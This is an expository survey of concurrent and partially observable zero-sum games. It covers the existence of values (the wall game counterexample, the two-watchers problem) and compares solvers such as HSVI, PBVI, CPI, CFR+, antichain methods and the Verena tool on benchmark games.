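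### Does every game of this kind have a value?

Without probabilities or access levels, neither player may have a winning strategy if the game contains a race. Suppose each player has one move, the two moves conflict, and whoever moves first wins. Receptivity requires every strategy to allow the opponent to move first, so neither player has a winning strategy.

Clairambault, Gutierrez and Winskel (2012), in *The Winning Ways of Concurrent Games*, prove that one player has a winning strategy in every race-free game whose plays are all finite. In matching pennies without levels, the player who wins if the game stalls has a winning strategy. Gutierrez and Winskel extended the theorem in 2013 to infinite plays with Borel winning conditions. The extension also requires bounded concurrency, meaning that no move of one player is concurrent with infinitely many moves of the other.

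In *Distributed Games and Strategies*, Winskel conjectures that, among games with probabilities and access levels, every race-free game of finite width with a Borel payoff has a value. The conjecture had no proof in 2016. A proof would extend to these games much of the theory of Blackwell games, which have a value by Martin's theorem.

Whether the conjecture is true depends on what "finite width" means, and Winskel does not define it there. It could mean that only finitely many moves are available at any point, or that only finitely many moves in a play can be concurrent with one another. The wall game from the previous section is a counterexample on both readings.

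In the event structure for the wall game, each player has two conflicting moves for every night, "paint" and "wait", and both depend on the player having waited on all earlier nights. All of Player 1's moves are on one level and all of Player 2's are on another, incomparable level, so neither player ever learns what the other did. As we saw, the game has no value, even though it is race-free, its payoff is Borel, at most four moves are available at any point, and at most two moves in a play are concurrent with one another.

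A stricter reading would also limit the number of moves that exclude one another. This would rule out the wall game, but also matching pennies repeated forever, which is a Blackwell game.

Bounded concurrency is a more promising condition. The wall game violates it, because Player 1's first move is concurrent with all of Player 2's moves. Under bounded concurrency, for each move the opponent makes, a player who keeps moving eventually makes only moves that depend on it, and the player's access levels must then let them see it. This resembles the condition in Shmaya's theorem, which guarantees a value if players eventually learn about past moves. But that theorem is about games played in rounds, so it does not directly prove the amended conjecture. It is unclear whether anyone has since proved a version with this condition.

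### The problem of the two watchers

Ordinary event structures cannot express some simple team strategies once probabilities are involved. Suppose the guards win if the bell rings when at least one gate opens and stays silent otherwise. They should always win if a watcher at each gate rings the bell when that gate opens. If both gates open, the watchers race to ring the bell, and it doesn't matter who rings it first.

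As before, $S$ needs a separate ringing event for each watcher, and these two events conflict. Let their probabilities be $p$ and $q$. If both gates open, the drop condition requires $p+q\le1$, so at least one of $p$ and $q$ is at most 1/2. By independence, these probabilities stay the same if only one gate opens, and the thieves can choose to open just the gate with probability at most 1/2.

The guards can win with probability at least 2/3 by sometimes ringing the bell without waiting, although Winskel concludes that they can do no better than 1/2. If they ring without waiting with probability 1/3, and give each watcher's event probability 1/3 as well, they win with probability 2/3 when one gate opens or neither does, and with probability 1 when both do.

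They cannot do better than this. Let $s$ be the probability that the bell rings if no gate opens, and let $s_f$ and $s_b$ be the probabilities if only the front or only the back gate opens. The drop condition with both gates open gives $s_f+s_b-s\le1$. If the thieves open neither gate, only the front gate or only the back gate, each with probability 1/3, the guards win with probability

$$\frac{(1-s)+s_f+s_b}{3}\le\frac23.$$

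de Visme and Winskel (2016), in *Strategies with Parallel Causes*, extend event structures so that several teammates can race to make the same move. An older generalization also lets one event have several alternative causes, but it does not allow the hiding step that composition requires. The new version supports both hiding and probabilities.

### A theory of composition

Most work on these strategies uses them to describe the meaning of programs. A program is modelled as a strategy and its environment as the opponent, and connecting two programs means composing their strategies. Castellan, Clairambault and colleagues (2018) apply probabilistic concurrent games to programs that make random choices. Fernandes, de Visme and Valiron (2024), in *Non-deterministic, probabilistic, and quantum effects through the lens of event structures*, use event structures without games to model small programming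 languages with parallel steps.

Montacute and Winskel's *Concurrent Games over Relational Structures* (2024) applies the theory to games that logicians use to measure what a logical language can express. Paquet and Winskel study games with interchangeable copies of the same move, which are needed to model programs that use an input more than once. They determine exactly which strategies copy-cat leaves unchanged in these games, up to two notions of equivalence.

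In *Concurrent Strategies on Games with Algebras*, Huriot-Tattegrain (2024) set out to add imperfect information to games whose moves assign values to variables, and then to study optimal strategies for them. Progress was limited, partly because strategies in these games do not compose as well as ordinary ones.

The theory has few synthesis algorithms. A designer can use it to work out what happens when two given components interact, but usually not to find a component that wins. Winskel describes a wider division between research on the meaning of programs and research on algorithms, and hopes that strategies between games can help bridge it by turning solutions of one problem into solutions of another. The known synthesis algorithms for the games with chance and partial observation in the earlier sections rely on rounds, because they update a player's belief set after each one.

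## How well do current algorithms solve these games in practice?

No algorithm can approximate the value of every game that may go on forever. Practical solvers avoid this problem by fixing the number of rounds (the horizon) or by discounting later rewards.

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, each round counts for 5% less than the one before, so the rounds after the first $T$ make up a share $\gamma^T$ of the total weight. For $T=90$ this share is below 1%, so an algorithm can ignore those rounds and still find the value to within 1% of the range of possible payoffs.

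With a fixed horizon, each player has finitely many pure strategies, so the value can be found by solving a linear program, which maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints. This program is hard to solve because it is large. In Adversarial Tiger, a standard test game, one room holds a treasure and another a tiger, and both players get noisy clues about which is which. The game has two states. Player 1 has three actions, Player 2 has two, and each receives one of two signals per round. Before the tenth move, Player 1 can have $6^9$ different private histories, or about 10 million, and Player 2 can have $4^9 = 262{,}144$.

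When players receive private signals, a solver may have to consider 2.6 trillion pairs of histories. If the players instead shared their signals and saw each other's actions, a common belief distribution could replace all these histories.

### Closing in on the value of a one-sided game

If Player 2 sees everything, the value depends only on Player 1's belief distribution. Suppose a building has one bright exit and one dim exit. A guard always catches Player 2 at the bright exit, but only half the time at the dim one. Player 2 knows which exit is bright, but Player 1 knows only the probability $p$ that it is the left one.

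If Player 1 guards the left exit with probability 1/3, they win with probability at least 1/3 when that exit is bright and at least 1/6 when it is dim. This guarantees an overall winning probability of $(1+p)/6$. Guarding the left exit with probability 2/3 guarantees $(2-p)/6$. The value of the game is the larger of these two guarantees.

Every strategy of Player 1 gives a straight line of this kind, because Player 2 knows the state and can choose the worst reply for each state separately. The value at each belief is the height of the highest line there, so the value is a convex function of the belief.

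Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) uses this shape to bound the value from above and below. Any set of strategies for Player 1 gives a lower bound at every belief. For the upper bound, good estimates at a few beliefs are enough, because a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In the example, the value is 1/3 at $p=0$ and $p=1$, so it is at most 1/3 everywhere. Once the algorithm finds that the value at $p=1/2$ is 1/4, the upper bound at $p=1/4$ falls to 7/24, which is the exact value there.

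In a longer game, HSVI starts with crude bounds and repeatedly simulates play from the initial belief. It follows the signals that contribute most to the remaining gap between the bounds, then tightens the bounds at each belief it visited, in reverse order. A gap after $t$ rounds is weighted by only $\gamma^t$ at the initial belief, so each simulation can end after finitely many rounds.

The algorithm stops when the upper and lower bounds at the initial belief differ by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$, so the error in the computed value is guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon$. Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least the lower bound, and can therefore secure the value to within $\varepsilon$ without knowing how Player 2 plays.

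Smith and Simmons introduced HSVI for POMDPs in 2004, and Horák and colleagues published a version for one-sided games in 2023. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) apply that version to games in which Player 2 sees the state and chooses, within limits, what Player 1 observes. They split each round in two, so that Player 2 first picks the observation and Player 1 then acts. They discount each half by $\sqrt\gamma$ and multiply rewards in the second half by $1/\sqrt\gamma$, which leaves the total payoff unchanged. They tested the method on small games with known solutions and on the Atari game Freeway, planning 12 periods ahead.

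### Planning with two private histories

When both players see only part of the game, Player 1's belief distribution no longer determines the value. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the occupancy state, a joint distribution over the hidden state and both players' private histories.

Consider the two-night guarding game, but suppose Player 2 does not learn where the guard stood. If both players toss fair coins on the first night, the occupancy state afterward is:

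| State | Player 1 guarded | Player 2 picked | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| caught | L | L | 1/8 |
| left | L | L | 1/8 |
| right | L | R | 1/4 |
| left | R | L | 1/4 |
| right | R | R | 1/8 |
| caught | R | R | 1/8 |

The table contains each player's beliefs. If Player 1 guarded the left exit and noticed nothing, only the second and third rows remain. Their probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives the beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3 that we found with Bayes' rule.

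A decision rule gives a player's action probabilities in one round for every private history. Let $\sigma_t$ and $\tau_t$ be the players' decision rules in round $t$. The next occupancy state is

$$x_{t+1}(l,\,h_1ic,\,h_2jd)=\sum_k x_t(k,h_1,h_2)\,\sigma_t(h_1)(i)\,\tau_t(h_2)(j)\,p(c,d,l\mid k,i,j).$$

The current occupancy state and the two decision rules therefore determine everything that matters for the future. This makes dynamic programming possible, which solves the last round first and works backward:

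$$v_t(x)=\max_{\sigma_t}\min_{\tau_t}\bigl[r(x,\sigma_t,\tau_t)+\gamma\,v_{t+1}(x')\bigr].$$

Here $r$ is the expected reward in the current round and $x'$ is the next occupancy state.

Neither player knows the occupancy state during play, because it depends on both players' decision rules. Earlier methods still let a planner react to it, and then needed extra bookkeeping to produce a strategy that a player could carry out. Escudie and colleagues instead give each player the set of all occupancy states consistent with that player's own decision rules. They prove that the resulting game has the same value as the original and that optimal strategies in either game can be converted into optimal strategies in the other.

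The value function has a more complicated shape than in one-sided games. Once Player 1's strategy is fixed, Player 2 can choose a separate reply for each of their private histories, but not for each hidden state. The worst case for Player 1 is therefore a concave function of the occupancy state, not a linear one, and the value function is the maximum of many such functions.

### What point-based value iteration achieves

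There are infinitely many occupancy states, so Escudie and colleagues use point-based value iteration (PBVI), which updates the value only at a finite sample of them. Nearby occupancy states have similar values, so a denser sample gives a better strategy.

They measure a strategy by its exploitability, which is how far its guaranteed payoff falls below the value when the opponent replies as well as possible. Without discounting, their error bound for a game of $T$ rounds comes to

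$$\varepsilon\le 2mT(T+1)\,\delta,$$

where rewards lie between $-m$ and $m$, and $\delta$ is the largest distance from any situation that can arise to the nearest sampled one. In Adversarial Tiger with 10 rounds, $m = 1.25$, so a guaranteed exploitability of 0.05 requires $\delta$ to be below 0.0002. Checking such a $\delta$ would mean searching an infinite set of situations. The algorithm also saves time by pruning, which discards stored functions and sample points that seem redundant. If it prunes both, the bound may no longer hold.

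The measured exploitability is therefore more informative. To compute it, we fix Player 1's strategy and solve the POMDP that Player 2 then faces.

The 2025 paper compares PBVI with Delage and colleagues' version of HSVI for two-sided games and with CFR+, an algorithm from research on games like poker. CFR+ repeatedly plays the game against itself, records how much better each action would have done after each private history, and shifts probability toward the actions that would have done better. In a zero-sum game, this process approaches an optimal strategy.

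At horizon 4, HSVI exceeded its two-hour limit in seven of eight test games, and CFR+ ran out of memory in four. HSVI needs a constraint for every pure decision rule of Player 2. In Adversarial Tiger, Player 2 has 64 possible histories before the fourth move and two actions after each, so there are $2^{64}$ rules. PBVI finished all eight games, and it needs constraints only for the functions it has stored.

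The algorithms sometimes finished with a poor strategy. In Pursuit-Evasion, the players move on a small grid and Player 1 can lose up to 100 points in a round. On one board at horizon 4, PBVI without pruning estimated the value as 0, the best possible result, but its strategy had an exploitability of 95. The best pruned version reduced this to 6. In the five games tested at horizon 10, computing the exploitability of PBVI's strategies took too long, so the paper reports only estimated values.

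### One player at a time

The slowest part of PBVI is the linear program that updates the value at each sampled point. It combines every stored function with every action and signal of Player 2. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits this calculation into two steps. The planner first chooses Player 1's decision rule and then Player 2's, although the players still move simultaneously in the game.

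Letting Player 2 choose second does not reduce what Player 1 can guarantee, because Player 2 responds only to Player 1's probabilities, not to the action drawn from them, and a guarantee must hold against the best such response anyway. This order lets the first step reuse the stored functions without considering Player 2's actions and signals again.

The next table shows some of the results. Each entry gives the running time in seconds, followed by the exploitability. In Recycling, two robots with limited battery power compete to clean a room.

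| Game | Horizon | Sequential PBVI | Original PBVI | HSVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 3 | 27 s, 0.00 | 5 s, 0.00 | 430 s, 0.00 | 6 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling | 10 | 1,616 s, 0.00 | 23,798 s, 0.05 | Timeout | Out of memory |
| Adversarial Tiger | 5 | 30 s, 0.00 | 51 s, 0.00 | Timeout | 181 s, 0.01 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 287 s, 0.02 | 7,648 s, 0.05 | Timeout | Out of memory |
| Adversarial Tiger | 14 | 1,840 s, 0.18 | Timeout | Timeout | Out of memory |
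| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 450 s, 0.08 | 1,685 s, 0.06 | Timeout | Out of memory |

The sequential version is up to 27 times as fast as the original at longer horizons, but can be slower at short ones. In Escudie and colleagues' results, its exploitability is slightly higher than the original's for Competitive Tiger at horizons 4, 5 and 7, although they write that it is never higher.

They also describe the new update as polynomial, but this refers to the amount of data the algorithm stores. The number of private histories can still grow exponentially with the horizon. The sequential version has the same theoretical error bound as the original, and the bound still depends on a dense sample.

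### Improving a pair of strategies

PBVI spends much of its time on situations that good players may never reach. Conservative policy iteration (CPI), described in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026), concentrates on situations that arise when both players use their current strategies. It starts with one strategy for each player and repeatedly follows the pair through the game. In each round, a linear program finds a better decision rule for each player, assuming that this player's later rules stay the same and that the opponent replies as well as possible.

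The algorithm then moves only part of the way toward the improvement:

$$\text{new rule}=(1-\alpha_k)\cdot\text{old rule}+\alpha_k\cdot\text{improved rule}.$$

The step sizes $\alpha_k$ must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with $\alpha_k = 1/k$. The strategies can then change as much as necessary, but can also settle because later changes become small enough. Adding a little random play to the strategies keeps every history possible.

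Under further conditions on the accuracy of the updates, the strategies converge to optimal ones with probability 1. This guarantee holds only in the limit and does not bound the error when the algorithm stops. The evidence for CPI in practice is therefore its measured performance, and the paper only approximates the exploitability. In the Broadcast Channel game, two players share a channel that only one can use at a time.

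| Game | Horizon | CPI | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 50 | 217 s, 0.00 | Timeout | 718 s, 0.03 |
| Broadcast Channel | 100 | 1,920 s, 0.03 | Timeout | 10,042 s, 0.2 |
| Recycling | 10 | 505 s, 0.07 | 3,232 s, 0.06 | 1,249 s, 0.15 |
| Recycling | 100 | 4,180 s, 0.68 | Timeout | 13,087 s, 2 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 824 s, 0.24 | 956 s, 0.18 | 3,901 s, 0.3 |

CPI can handle much longer horizons than PBVI, but the strategies it finds are not always good. In Recycling at horizon 100, the value is about 4.9 and the exploitability is 0.68, so a well-prepared opponent can take away about 14% of the value. In Adversarial Tiger, PBVI still finds a better strategy because its sample is broader.

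CFR+ also does much better here than in the two earlier papers, where it ran out of memory in Recycling at horizon 5. The new version merges private histories that are equivalent in probability, so at least part of the earlier failure came from how the program stored histories. CPI depends on similar reductions. Without pruning, it took 2,176 seconds instead of 29 to solve the Broadcast Channel game at horizon 5.

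It is unclear whether CPI or sequential PBVI is better, because neither paper compares them and the two papers report different results for the original PBVI. In Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, one paper reports 7,648 seconds and an exploitability of 0.05 for it, while the other reports 956 seconds and 0.18.

All the games in these two tables have at most four hidden states. Neither 2026 paper tests Pursuit-Evasion, which has 16 to 81 states and caused the worst failures in 2025.

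### Storing only the largest belief sets

Algorithms based on belief sets determine exactly whether Player 1 can win surely or almost surely. Their main problem is the number of belief sets, which antichains can reduce.

Suppose Player 2 hides in one of 20 rooms, and Player 1 can win almost surely if they can rule out the cellar or the attic. There are 786,431 good belief sets, but each is contained in either the set of all rooms except the cellar or the set of all rooms except the attic. An algorithm can store these two sets and check whether a belief set is contained in either one. The two sets form an antichain, a collection in which no set contains another.

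The algorithm can also update the collection without listing all the good sets. Suppose it finds that Player 1 must also be able to rule out the garage or the roof. It then intersects each old maximal set with the set of all rooms except the garage, and separately with the set of all rooms except the roof. This gives four new maximal sets of 18 rooms each.

The worst case is still exponential with antichains. If a belief set were good exactly when it contained at most 10 of the 20 rooms, the algorithm would have to store all 184,756 sets of 10 rooms, which is almost a fifth of all belief sets.

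Chatterjee and Doyen point out that antichains also work for pure strategies against an opponent who sees everything. The algorithm then stores pairs of belief and obligation sets and need not construct the full game, which can have up to $3^n$ pairs.

### Learning what to remember

Antichains do not help if the belief sets themselves become too complicated to store, as can happen when positions and speeds are real numbers. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) addresses this problem for safety objectives. Its tool, Verena, first searches for a few quantities that Player 1 should remember and then computes a strategy that uses them.

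In their main example, a robot moves one unit to the right each round toward a wall seven units away. The wall has two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and can move up or down by at most one unit per round. After the first round, a beacon gives it a single height reading that is exactly one unit too high or too low, and the robot does not know which.

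The robot can win by remembering one number, $w$. It stores the beacon's reading as $w$ and adds each later vertical move to it. Its true height is then always $w-1$ or $w+1$. If it steers $w$ to a number between 1 and 2, one of these heights is in the lower door and the other is in the upper, so the robot gets through without learning which height is correct.

To prove this, the algorithm needs both $w$ and a record of which heights are compatible with each value of $w$. If it recorded only that the height is within 1 of $w$, then $w=1.5$ would allow heights from 0.5 to 2.5, including some at which the robot hits the wall.

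Verena works in two phases:

1. It examines safe plays of limited length and looks for a pattern in the resulting belief sets. The pattern gives it the quantities to remember and the hidden states compatible with them.
2. It solves a game in which the remembered quantities are the state. After each observation, Player 1 must choose new values that cover every hidden state that is still possible. Both players see everything in this game, and formulas describe the infinitely many states and actions.

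Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems from drone and landing control, robot navigation and network traffic control, all with infinitely many states and actions. It solved 29, either by finding a winning strategy or by proving that none exists, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. Earlier general-purpose tools require a finite set of actions. On versions of the problems with finitely many actions, Verena solved more than the earlier tool tested and scaled better as the number of actions grew.

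Any strategy that Verena finds is safe in every play, but the tool does not always produce an answer, as the unsolved problem shows. Its model has no probabilities, but adding them would not affect almost-sure safety in the finite games of the earlier sections.
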